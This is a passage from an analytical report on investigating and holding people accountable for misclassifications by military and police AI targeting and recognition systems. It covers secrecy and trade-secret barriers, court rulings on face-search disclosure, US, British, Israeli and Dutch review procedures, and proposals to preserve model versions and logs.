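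| Tornado | "Anti-radiation missile" | Exact criteria, full Army inquiry (US Army) | None known | Secrecy |
| Iran Air 655 | Correct track of a climbing aircraft | Ship's entry into Iranian waters, until 1992 (US Navy) | No discipline recommended; lawsuit dismissed; US paid families | Secrecy |
| Gettysburg | Friendly jets shown as "unknown" | Many conclusions, most penalties (US Navy) | Captain relieved of command | Secrecy |
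| Barisha | A vehicle | Image, label, second review (Pentagon) | Claim of harm rejected | Secrecy |
| Lavender | Scores from 1 to 100, according to officers | Model, accuracy check, target files (Israeli military) | None known | Secrecy |
| Minab | School site recommended as a military facility, according to anonymous sources | Investigation report, software logs (Pentagon) | No discipline known; Iran has submitted evidence to foreign courts | Secrecy |
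| Robert Williams | Ninth candidate in a face search | Why he ranked ninth (police and vendor) | City paid $300,000 and changed its rules | None that stopped the case |
| Kenwood | False gun alert | Version, threshold, training data (Omnilert) | Lawsuit pending | Company secrecy |

Secrecy was the main obstacle to accountability in seven of the nine cases, and complexity was the main obstacle in none. Four of those seven involved no learned model or had an error that began outside one. The Pentagon could disclose who bypassed the warnings before the Minab strike without understanding Maven's internal computations.

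The cases also suggest that accountability does not always require an explanation of the system's error. Detroit compensated Williams although nobody had established why the software ranked him ninth. It was enough to show that police had arrested him without independent evidence. In Tempe, a court convicted the operator although the public evidence did not fully explain the car's labels. That outcome is less reassuring, because the person nearest the accident was easier to prosecute than the people who had designed the software and removed the second operator.

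An explanation does not guarantee accountability. The inspector general explained how people made the mistake behind the 2021 Kabul strike, but the military disciplined nobody.

The claim that the outputs of learned models cannot be explained is harder to test. There appears to be no published inquiry into a military or security misclassification in which investigators had the model, its training data, the original input and the scores, and still could not explain the output. Tempe comes closest, but the public file lacked the training data. The absence of such a case is weak evidence that these models can be explained, because no outsider has had full access to Maven, Lavender or Omnilert's software. Developers with full access to their own models often cannot trace one output to one cause, so investigators given the same access might well be unable to explain a misclassification.

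The Vincennes investigators had nearly full access but still failed to explain a human error, a sailor's false reports that the aircraft was descending. They could still recommend a better display, because preventing the next error did not require knowing what the sailor was thinking. Investigators can sometimes recommend ways to prevent a model's next error, too, without knowing how the model produced the last one.

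### Legal barriers to disclosure

The most common barrier is official secrecy. Officials classify information if they think its release could harm national security, and American courts seldom overrule them. In a typical example, Shabibi reports that the Pentagon never released the results of its second review of the strike at Barisha. Secrecy is often partly justified, because an enemy who knew Patriot's exact criteria could design a missile to evade them. Withholding the names of those who approved a procedure is harder to justify.

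The US government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of a case if disclosing it would endanger national security. If the case cannot go ahead without that evidence, the judge may dismiss it. In 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. Relatives and survivors sued the companies behind Phalanx, the ship's automatic defensive gun, alleging that it was defective. Federal appeals courts upheld the dismissal of two such suits, in 1991 and 1992, without deciding whether the gun was defective, because a trial would have required secret details of how it worked.

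The Supreme Court recognised the state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after a bomber carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia. The Air Force refused to give its accident report to the widows of three civilians, and the court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report became public decades later, and it contained a good deal about poor maintenance but little about the secret equipment.

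The safety privilege protects what witnesses tell military safety investigators in confidence. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), manufacturers of ejection equipment wanted witness statements about an ejection that had badly injured an Air Force pilot. The Supreme Court allowed the Air Force to withhold them. A promise of confidentiality encourages people to admit mistakes, which can save later crews. But if an operator tells only the safety investigators that a display was misleading, an injured person's lawyers may never learn of it.

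*Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988) gives contractors a defence of their own. A company is generally not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government of any dangers that only the company knew about. This test suits a written rule better than a learned model. A specification might require 95% accuracy without mentioning tractors with raised loaders, and it is debatable whether that is reasonably precise.

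Companies can also share the government's protection from lawsuits over wartime actions. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the United States and companies involved in building Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because the law bars claims arising from the combat activities of American forces, and it applied the same reasoning to the companies. The court therefore did not have to consider whether the ship's displays were badly designed. In 1996 the US agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. States often make such payments after mistaken attacks, but Pacholska notes that the payments don't show whether an attack was lawful, since states also make them after obvious violations.

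Phalanx and Aegis followed written rules that their engineers could have explained, but the law kept those explanations out of court long before armed forces used machine learning models.

### State v. Arteaga and the right to examine a face search

Vendors of civilian software rely on trade secrecy more than on any other barrier. New Jersey's courts have considered it in more detail than most courts have, but it was not the main problem in their best-known facial recognition case.

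In November 2019 a robber struck an employee of a shop in West New York, New Jersey, with a pistol and escaped with $8,950. A state intelligence centre ran a face search and found no match, but offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent the raw video to the New York Police Department, which chose its own still and returned Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two employees then picked him out of photo line-ups, though one of them was absent during the robbery and had seen the man only on an earlier visit and in the video.

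Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items, including the software's name and version, its source code and error rates, the edits made to the image, and the analyst's qualifications. Prosecutors supplied two, his photograph with its score and the list of candidates. Many of the searches had produced two sets of candidates, so the defence could not tell whether police had used one program or two.

The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, ruled in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023) that Arteaga was entitled to the rest of the information. The judges reasoned that if the facial recognition search had returned the wrong man, the witnesses never had a chance to pick the right one. The other candidates might also have included the robber. Prosecutors had not claimed that the information was a trade secret. They argued that Arteaga should get it from New York himself, but the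 court put that burden on them because the technology was new and untested.

The ruling did little to help Arteaga. New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024) reports that prosecutors said they could not provide the details, largely because the search had taken place in another state. After nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, Arteaga pleaded guilty so that he could return to his children. He had denied the robbery, and because of the plea, no court ever tested the match. Public defenders told the Monitor that prosecutors in other cases were also saying they had no information about the software. Some vendors make their customers sign non-disclosure agreements.

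In June 2026 New Jersey's Supreme Court narrowed the rule. Police investigating a murder in Jersey City had run a face search on an Instagram photograph and charged Tybear Miles, although no witness had identified him as the gunman. He ranked eighth of ten in one search, and five pictures of him took the first five places in another. When prosecutors asked the New Jersey State Police about the search, the force said it had no record of one, so it was unclear where the results had come from.

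Justice Fasciale (2026), in *State v. Tybear Miles*, wrote for a unanimous court that prosecutors must identify the tools they used and disclose how they used them. The disclosure includes the software's version, published error rates, the database, the operator and any edits to the image. To obtain source code or other proprietary information, a defendant must show a "particularized need", and the judge can order that only the defence may see it. The standard comes from *State v. Pickett*, a 2021 case about DNA software. Miles's lawyer had told the court that he did not know whether the source code would help.

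This order of priority is sensible because an expert with the image, the version and the candidate list could repeat the search using a different still and see whether the defendant dropped off the list. The source code would reveal much less, because most of what a face recognition model has learned is stored in its numerical parameters rather than in the code. But prosecutors cannot hand over records that nobody kept, and the ruling leaves the trial judge to decide what happens if they fail to comply. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reports that New Jersey still has no statewide rules on police use of the technology, more than four years after the attorney general's office asked for public comments.

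### Explainable models, or tests and logs

Opinion is divided on whether armed forces need explainable models. *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists AI's black-box nature among the technology's risks. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that black-box decisions may obscure human accountability. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) call for explainability in their title, *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*.

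The best reason for wanting explanations applies before an attack. In *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Gbele points out that a commander has a legal duty to verify targets, which is difficult if nobody can see how the system arrived at a classification. She argues that the duty must therefore include checking the system's reliability, and that having a person approve the result is not enough.

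Others think people can rely on a system they do not fully understand if it behaves as expected. Arthur Holland Michel's 2020 UNIDIR study, *The Black Box, Unlocked*, distinguishes between whether a system does what people expect (predictability) and whether they can grasp why (understandability). *Through a Glass, Darkly*, Branka Marijan's paper on transparency in military AI, likewise distinguishes explainability from reliability. A classifier could be reliable even if nobody can explain it, like a medicine that works for unknown reasons. It could also be easy to explain but often wrong, like Patriot's rule for anti-radiation missiles.

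Testing can establish reliability only within limits. If a model makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below about

3/*n*.

To show that a model mislabels fewer than one friendly aircraft in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake. The trials would also have to resemble the war in which the army uses it. UNIDIR (2021) warned that this is difficult because the environment in a conflict is harsh and changeable and the enemy tries to deceive the sensors. For example, thousands of trials without a mistake in the desert would not have predicted how Maven performed in snow.

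A model's explanation might reveal such a weakness before the army discovers it in combat. But current explanation methods can mislead, and a convincing false explanation could make a reviewer more willing to accept a wrong label. For investigating errors, logs and replays are the better choice for now. Bo suggests tamper-resistant records of each decision, which would also prevent an organisation from saying it does not know whether it used AI.

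The need for explanations before an attack varies with the task. An analyst who doubts that Maven has found a tank can look at the picture. At Minab, a reviewer needed the date and source of the database entry, which an ordinary program can display. The case for an explainable model is much stronger for software like Lavender, because a score of 85 gives an officer nothing to check. If the screen showed that the score was based mainly on three changes of address, the officer could consider whether the man had moved to escape the bombing, but 20 seconds would probably be too little time to do that.

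## How militaries review incidents

Investigators can use logs and test reports only if they have the power to collect them. After a mistaken attack, an armed force can open up to four kinds of review, and its choice largely determines who sees the evidence. A command investigation establishes facts for a commander, who may then discipline people or change procedures. A safety investigation looks only for ways to prevent another accident. A civilian harm assessment examines whether an operation killed or injured civilians, and how. A criminal inquiry looks for evidence of an offence.

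The table describes the American versions.

| Review | Who orders it | Evidence it can compel | What it publishes | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command investigation | A commander | Military records; answers from service members, unless these might incriminate them | Sometimes a redacted report, often much later | Discipline, training and procedures, if the commander agrees |
| Safety investigation | A commander or safety authority in the service concerned | Military records and wreckage; witnesses may speak in confidence | Some facts, but not confidential statements | Equipment, training and procedures, but not discipline |
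| Civilian harm assessment | A regional commander or a delegate | Military data; outsiders give information voluntarily | A short result in a periodic report | The official casualty count, condolences and future practice |
| Criminal inquiry | Military criminal investigators, often after a commander's report | Searches and seizures, with legal authority; suspects may stay silent | Charges and trials, but little if nobody is charged | Punishment of individuals |

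One wrong label can set off several of these reviews. Suppose an image model labels a farm lorry as a rocket launcher, and the resulting strike kills the driver and an American soldier nearby. Under the US Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), an instruction usually called DoDI 3000.17, the investigation of the driver's death should exclude the soldier's, which belongs in a separate inquiry. Meanwhile, a safety team may be interviewing the same crew in confidence.

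### Command investigations in the US Army and Navy

The US Army's rules are in Army Regulation 15-6, *Procedures for Administrative Investigations and Boards of Officers* (2016). A commander appoints an investigating officer, who collects documents and statements and reports what probably happened. According to a US Army guide, those who may order an informal investigation include commanders at any level, general officers, and principal staff officers or supervisors ranked major or above. Under the regulation, only a commander senior enough to convene a general court-martial may order an investigation into a death.

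The guide advises choosing the investigator by education, training, experience, length of service and temperament. A commander using these criteria could pick an officer who understands machine learning, or an experienced infantry officer who doesn't know to ask which version of the model was in use. Specialists can assist the investigator if someone realises early enough that they are needed.

After a legal review, the commander who ordered the investigation can approve, change or reject the investigating officer's findings. This makes sense for discipline, which is a commander's job, but it is a weakness when the findings concern the commander's own decisions, such as setting a deadline that left no time to check targets.

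The Navy's equivalent rules are in the Manual of the Judge Advocate General, issued by its chief lawyer. A captain or admiral can order a preliminary inquiry to decide what kind of investigation is needed. A command investigation, like the one on USS Gettysburg, comes next, and the investigating officer normally has 30 days to report. For the most serious cases, the Navy can convene a court of inquiry, which can summon civilians. That power would matter if the best witness were an engineer at the company that built the classifier, because an ordinary investigating officer would have to rely on the company's goodwill or its contract to interview the engineer.

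The 30 days cover only the officer's work. Senior commanders then add endorsements, as Crist and Crowe did to Fogarty's report on Iran Air 655, and other officials decide what to release. An outside investigator, like the general who examined the Minab strike, can make the fact-finding more independent without gaining any say over what is released.

### Safety investigations

Safety investigators are usually better equipped to find a fault in a machine. Their boards include people trained in accident investigation, and engineers from the manufacturer can take part.

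The Pentagon's accident rules require a legal investigation of every friendly-fire incident and allow a safety investigation at the same time or afterwards. If an automated battery shot down a friendly jet, the incident could get both. But a missile strike does not ordinarily count as an accident if the missile works properly and destroys the building it was aimed at, even if that building is a school. The strikes at Barisha and Minab were therefore unlikely to get a safety investigation, which is the kind of review best suited to finding a software fault.

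Confidentiality also makes it harder for others to learn from the case. A safety board might find that a model misclassifies raised loaders as launchers, and the service might correct the problem, while other armed forces using the same model never hear of it. The services could avoid much of this by publishing technical findings separately from witness statements.

### What a damage assessment can establish

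Battle damage assessment comes before any of these reviews and has a different purpose. In the first stage, analysts judge whether the weapon hit and what it physically damaged. In the second, they judge whether the target still works. In the third, they consider the effect on the larger system the target belonged to, such as a network of radars.

Even a complete assessment might therefore not explain why a target had the wrong label. For Minab, though, the imagery review in the third stage would probably have shown when the fence and playground appeared.

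The third stage also seems to depend heavily on custom. One of Cohen's sources said DIA began its 2025 analysis of the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites without an explicit request from Central Command, because it assumed this was its usual job. That analysis caused political trouble, so DIA now has a reason to wait for a request.

### How a civilian harm assessment works

DoDI 3000.17 took effect in December 2023 and covers all American military operations that use force, including secret ones, except detention operations. A unit that learns of possible civilian casualties must report them to a civilian harm assessment cell at its regional command. The cell also collects reports from aid groups, journalists and the public. To start an assessment, it needs only the date, time and place of the incident, and some indication that American forces may have caused harm.

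In the initial review, staff compare the report with records of American operations. They have to search a wide enough area and period to allow for mistakes in the report. If they find an operation that fits, the cell or another unit carries out the full assessment. Nobody directly involved in the event may take part. The commander or a delegate then approves the result or sends it back.

The test is whether American forces "more likely than not" caused the harm. The US Department of Defense does not require imagery for this conclusion. This matters because a command may have no video of a strike's aftermath. Commands should also avoid calling reports "credible" or "non-credible". Central Command had dismissed the claim about the van at Barisha as "not credible". Under the newer standard, it would have had to say whether the strike had probably killed civilians.

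The command must reopen the assessment or start an investigation if new information could change the result. If reviewers find credible signs of a crime, they must stop, preserve the evidence and notify criminal investigators. The instruction also states that harm to civilians does not in itself show that anyone broke the law.

The list of data that commands must keep is the weakest part for a case involving AI. It includes the date, place and type of operation, the munitions, a description of the target, the units and platforms involved, the casualties, the lessons and any corrective action. It omits the version of any targeting software, the score the software gave and the age of the database entry, so a reviewer could complete every item without finding out whether software had proposed the target.

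The staff of an assessment cell must have expertise in intelligence, the use of weapons, civil-military relations and post-strike analysis, but expertise in software is not on the list. The instruction calls for timely work but lets each regional commander set specific deadlines. Commands must publish results at least every quarter, with exceptions for secrets, privacy, pending investigations and suspected disinformation. The commander decides when these exceptions apply, and the instruction gives bereaved families no legal rights, so nobody outside the military can enforce the schedule.

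### What was left of the system by 2026

The instruction was part of an August 2022 plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four by February 2025. The department had fully completed none by the deadline at the end of September. The Joint Staff disputed this and considered one objective finished.

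Some of the delay came before any cuts, because fourteen Pentagon organisations had trouble hiring and training qualified people, and the plan's steering committee did not decide who was responsible for each action until December 2024. One of the inspector's criticisms was about the terms that intelligence officers and crews use for levels of certainty, which the Joint Staff was supposed to standardise. These terms matter because a tentative identification can easily be taken as certain, as happened when the crew of USS Vincennes came to treat a "possible" F-14 as an F-14.

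In February 2025 a senior Pentagon official and the Secretary of the Army proposed large cuts to the programme. No decision was announced, but the Army stopped paying for a shared database of civilian harm and for instructors who taught officers to challenge a team's assumptions. The Air Force's inspector general had recommended that kind of challenge after the mistaken Kabul strike.

The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains commands and studies past cases, fell from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) takes these figures from the centre's unreleased annual report. Officials said the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

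Central Command's civilian-protection team shrank to one person. The Intercept puts its earlier size at ten, while Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) gives 16 and adds that the command had said it needed at least nine. One figure may count approved posts and the other the people actually in them. In early 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had asked senior commanders about cutting the programme, and all of them wanted to keep at least part of it. In a memo written about a year before the Minab strike, Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of "target misidentification".

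The effect on reviews is easier to see than the effect on strikes. In May 2026, after American forces had used 13,629 munitions against Iran, Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran. Many of its reports may be mistaken or concern Israeli strikes, but one person could not check them in a reasonable time. When Airwars tried to submit reports about Venezuela, Southern Command had no way to receive them.

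Some official counting continued. In August 2026 the Pentagon acknowledged that its operations in 2025 had killed 153 civilians and injured 243, according to *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026). Defense One attributes all of these casualties to the air campaign in Yemen, where Airwars tracked reports of at least 224 civilian deaths. The Pentagon's death count is about two-thirds of Airwars' minimum.

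The centre has also developed an AI assistant that analyses data about civilians in an area of operations. In one Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time needed for an assessment by 97%, which could help a small staff. But the published result covers only speed, and a fast assessment based on old data could also have misidentified the Minab school as a naval building. A better test would include buildings whose use has changed and count how many of those changes the assistant detects.

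American law still requires a policy on civilian casualties and a functioning centre. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the requirement for the centre. The inspector general recommended a plan for complying with the law, but the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, did not agree that a plan was needed. In April 2026 Colby had proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of its former size, and putting civilian-harm staff back in every regional command. Commanders supported this, but as of late August it was still a proposal.

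### Weapons that change after fielding

A separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its January 2023 version requires realistic testing before such a weapon enters service, and technology that the relevant personnel can audit. If developers change the system, or machine learning changes how it operates, they must test it again to make sure its safety features still work. A weapon that cannot carry out an engagement as the commander intended should stop or prompt its operator for further input.

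These rules would have helped with some of Patriot's problems, where a software change could correct one kind of misclassification and introduce another. But they mainly cover approval and design. The directive has no detailed procedure for investigating a weapon that has attacked the wrong object, and it fits targeting software like Maven poorly because Maven proposes targets for other systems to attack.

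In the defence authorisation act for 2024, Congress required the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days. No public revision from 2025 or 2026 is known. The act for 2025 added a yearly report on the autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved and deployed. Neither provision requires anyone to report misclassifications, so a committee could learn that a weapon had entered service without learning how often it had mistaken civilian vehicles for military ones.

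### British service inquiries and JSP 936

In Britain, service inquiries have replaced the Boards of Inquiry that investigated losses like that of the Tornado. Under the Armed Forces Act 2006, a senior authority convenes a panel, which can require service personnel to give evidence on oath. The panel establishes causes and makes recommendations without assigning blame, and its evidence is generally inadmissible in later disciplinary proceedings. This makes it more like an American safety investigation than a command investigation, but Britain usually publishes redacted reports on serious accidents.

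The Defence Safety Authority convenes the panel for such accidents. It is part of the UK Ministry of Defence but separate from the units it examines. Its Defence Accident Investigation Branch supplies full-time investigators, who can secure records before a panel is ready to start. This helps when software is involved, because a unit may overwrite its logs or update a model within days. The ministry has reorganised much of its safety administration, and in September it issued a new version of *JSP 815 Element 10* (2026), its rules on managing accidents and emergencies.

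The main British policy on military AI is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. According to AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, an entry in a database of AI policies, the policy requires the ministry to follow the law and five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, the mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. The policy also covers safety, security and assurance (showing that a system is fit for use).

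The UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that each major defence organisation has since appointed a senior officer responsible for compliance, so an investigator has someone to ask for test records. It is less clear how the policy would work after an accident. The principle of understanding suggests that somebody should be able to explain a wrong label, but an investigator also needs to know who must save the model, how quickly and for how long. A 2026 report by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, listed by the research aggregator Pulse Augur, identifies practical difficulties in turning the directive into assurance work.

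Britain's record of investigating civilian harm is much weaker than its record on accidents. For years the Ministry of Defence acknowledged only one civilian death from its long air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, a figure outside groups considered implausible. A service inquiry is a good way to find out why an aircraft crashed, but it can begin only after someone accepts that an incident happened.

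### Israel and the World Central Kitchen strike

Israel's army set up its General Staff fact-finding mechanism in 2014. Officers from outside the chain of command of the unit involved collect information about an incident and pass it to the Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer, who decides whether to order a criminal investigation. The army can also use the findings to dismiss officers or change procedures.

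On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones attacked three cars belonging to the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza and killed seven aid workers. The charity had coordinated its movements with the army. Four days later, the army published a summary of the mechanism's findings. Troops had seen a gunman on an aid lorry that the cars were escorting, and wrongly concluded that gunmen had moved into the cars. An officer approved the attack on the basis of a major's mistaken observation, from grainy drone video, that someone in the convoy was armed. The cars had the charity's logo on their roofs, but the drone's camera could not show it at night.

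The army called the attack a grave mistake and said the strikes on the second and third cars had also broken its procedures. It dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders, including the head of Southern Command. No published account attributes the misidentification to recognition software.

This review was unusually fast and specific compared with the other cases. The army described the false inference, admitted that details of the convoy had not reached the right people, and held senior officers responsible. But four days is a short time to find out why the army's coordination system had failed, or whether crews had made the same mistake before. World Central Kitchen asked for an independent commission because it did not trust the army to investigate its own failure.

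Australia, which lost one citizen in the strike, sent Mark Binskin, a former head of its armed forces, to examine Israel's review. Binskin concluded that the attack had not knowingly targeted the charity and that most of Israel's response was timely and appropriate. The drone video he saw had no sound, which matters because the error lay partly in what the officers told each other. Israel is not known to have charged anyone over the strike.

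The quick result in April 2024 was also unusual. Action on Armed Violence, a British research charity, examined 52 incidents between October 2023 and June 2025 that Israel had said it would investigate. One had led to a prison sentence, and in five others the army had found some violation or error. Seven had closed with no fault found, and 39 were still under review or had no reported outcome. The sample consists of cases reported in English-language media, so it may not be representative, but it suggests that foreign victims and international attention helped speed up the April 2024 result.

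Critics also object that the Military Advocate General's office both advises the army on the legality of its operations and decides whether to investigate them. If its lawyers had approved a rule giving officers 20 seconds to check a name from Lavender, the office would later have to judge attacks carried out under its own advice. An outside prosecutor would not have this conflict, but would depend on the army for the evidence.

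### The Netherlands after Hawija

Dutch forces report their use of weapons to civilian prosecutors, who decide whether to open a criminal case. This protects against a single commander closing a case alone, but it did not produce a full explanation of the Dutch air strike on Hawija, Iraq, in June 2015. The target was correctly identified as an Islamic State bomb factory, but the explosives inside destroyed much of the surrounding neighbourhood and killed at least 70 civilians. Prosecutors found no reason to charge anyone, and the public did not learn that the Netherlands was responsible until journalists reported it in 2019.

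The government then appointed an independent commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister. The commission could ask about policy and what ministers had told parliament, which criminal investigators examining the pilots' actions had little reason to do. In its January 2025 report, the commission criticised the Netherlands for relying too much on its allies' intelligence and for failing to recognise the danger to people living nearby. Soon after the report, the defence ministry found video from the strike that it had believed lost, which shows that even a well-run inquiry can miss evidence if the organisation under examination is responsible for finding it.

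The Dutch defence ministry has announced changes to how it records civilian harm and informs parliament about it. The next strike will test these changes, especially if an ally's software supplies the target. If the software were American, a Dutch investigator might have the pilot's recordings but need US permission to see why the target was on the list.

Allies have also worked on common practice. Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that a multinational group on protecting civilians met at NATO headquarters in September 2026. The United States co-founded the group but sent no delegation. Its absence makes an agreement on sharing evidence less likely, because many allies rely on American intelligence and targeting systems.

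### What international texts ask for

States must investigate possible war crimes by their own forces and prosecute where appropriate. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also cites a duty to make full reparation for violations, including compensation. It calls for the investigation of the Minab strike to consider what those responsible knew or should have known about the school. The duty to investigate possible war crimes does not settle how to investigate an honest misclassification, which may not be illegal.

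In 2019, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Geneva Academy, a law institute, published non-binding guidelines that advise armed forces to record their operations, secure evidence early and keep investigations independent and impartial. For an AI system, following this advice would reasonably include saving the model and its input.

In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It calls for auditable methods and for testing throughout a system's life. It too is voluntary, and it deals more with preventing failures than with investigating them.

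On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The decision creates no duty to keep logs or publish investigations. Negotiators could add such a duty, but rules limited to autonomous weapons might not cover software that recommends targets to people.

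### The procedures against one list

A review would need six things to explain a learned model's misclassification and prevent it from happening again. The table compares the closest known rules with what armed forces have done.

| Need | Closest adopted rule | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved model version and inputs | Directive 3000.09 asks for auditable weapons, but DoDI 3000.17 does not list software among the data to keep | Central Command could not say whether AI had helped to select the target of the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi |
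| Independent technical staff | Britain has a permanent accident branch, and American safety boards use specialists | The American civilian-protection centre may not investigate Minab |
| Access to the vendor | A US Navy court of inquiry can summon civilians | No military inquiry is known to have published a vendor's tests of a learned model |
| A deadline | Navy investigators normally have 30 days, but release has no fixed date | Israel published findings in four days; the Pentagon has published none on Minab after nine months |
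| Publication | DoDI 3000.17 requires quarterly results, with broad exceptions | The Navy released the Gettysburg report after a year, with many conclusions blacked out |
| A check on corrections | DoDI 3000.17 requires commands to act on lessons and report their progress | The Pentagon abandoned the database meant to collect them |

No procedure in the table meets all six needs. Britain's accident system probably comes closest, because it has permanent investigators and publishes regularly. However, its rules for preserving a learned model are unclear, and it does little for civilians harmed in air strikes. DoDI 3000.17 is the most detailed rule on civilian harm, and its main problem in 2026 is a lack of people to carry it out.

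Preserving the model would be the easiest improvement, because the Pentagon could add the software version, the input, the score and the age of the data to its existing list without creating a new office. Access to the vendor is harder to arrange after an accident, so armed forces should write it into contracts when they buy the software. A company could reasonably ask to keep its trade secrets confidential, but a military investigator can examine a model without publishing it.

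Investigators should replay the original input through the updated software and check that the change has not caused new errors elsewhere, because a note that the software was updated does not show that the correction worked.
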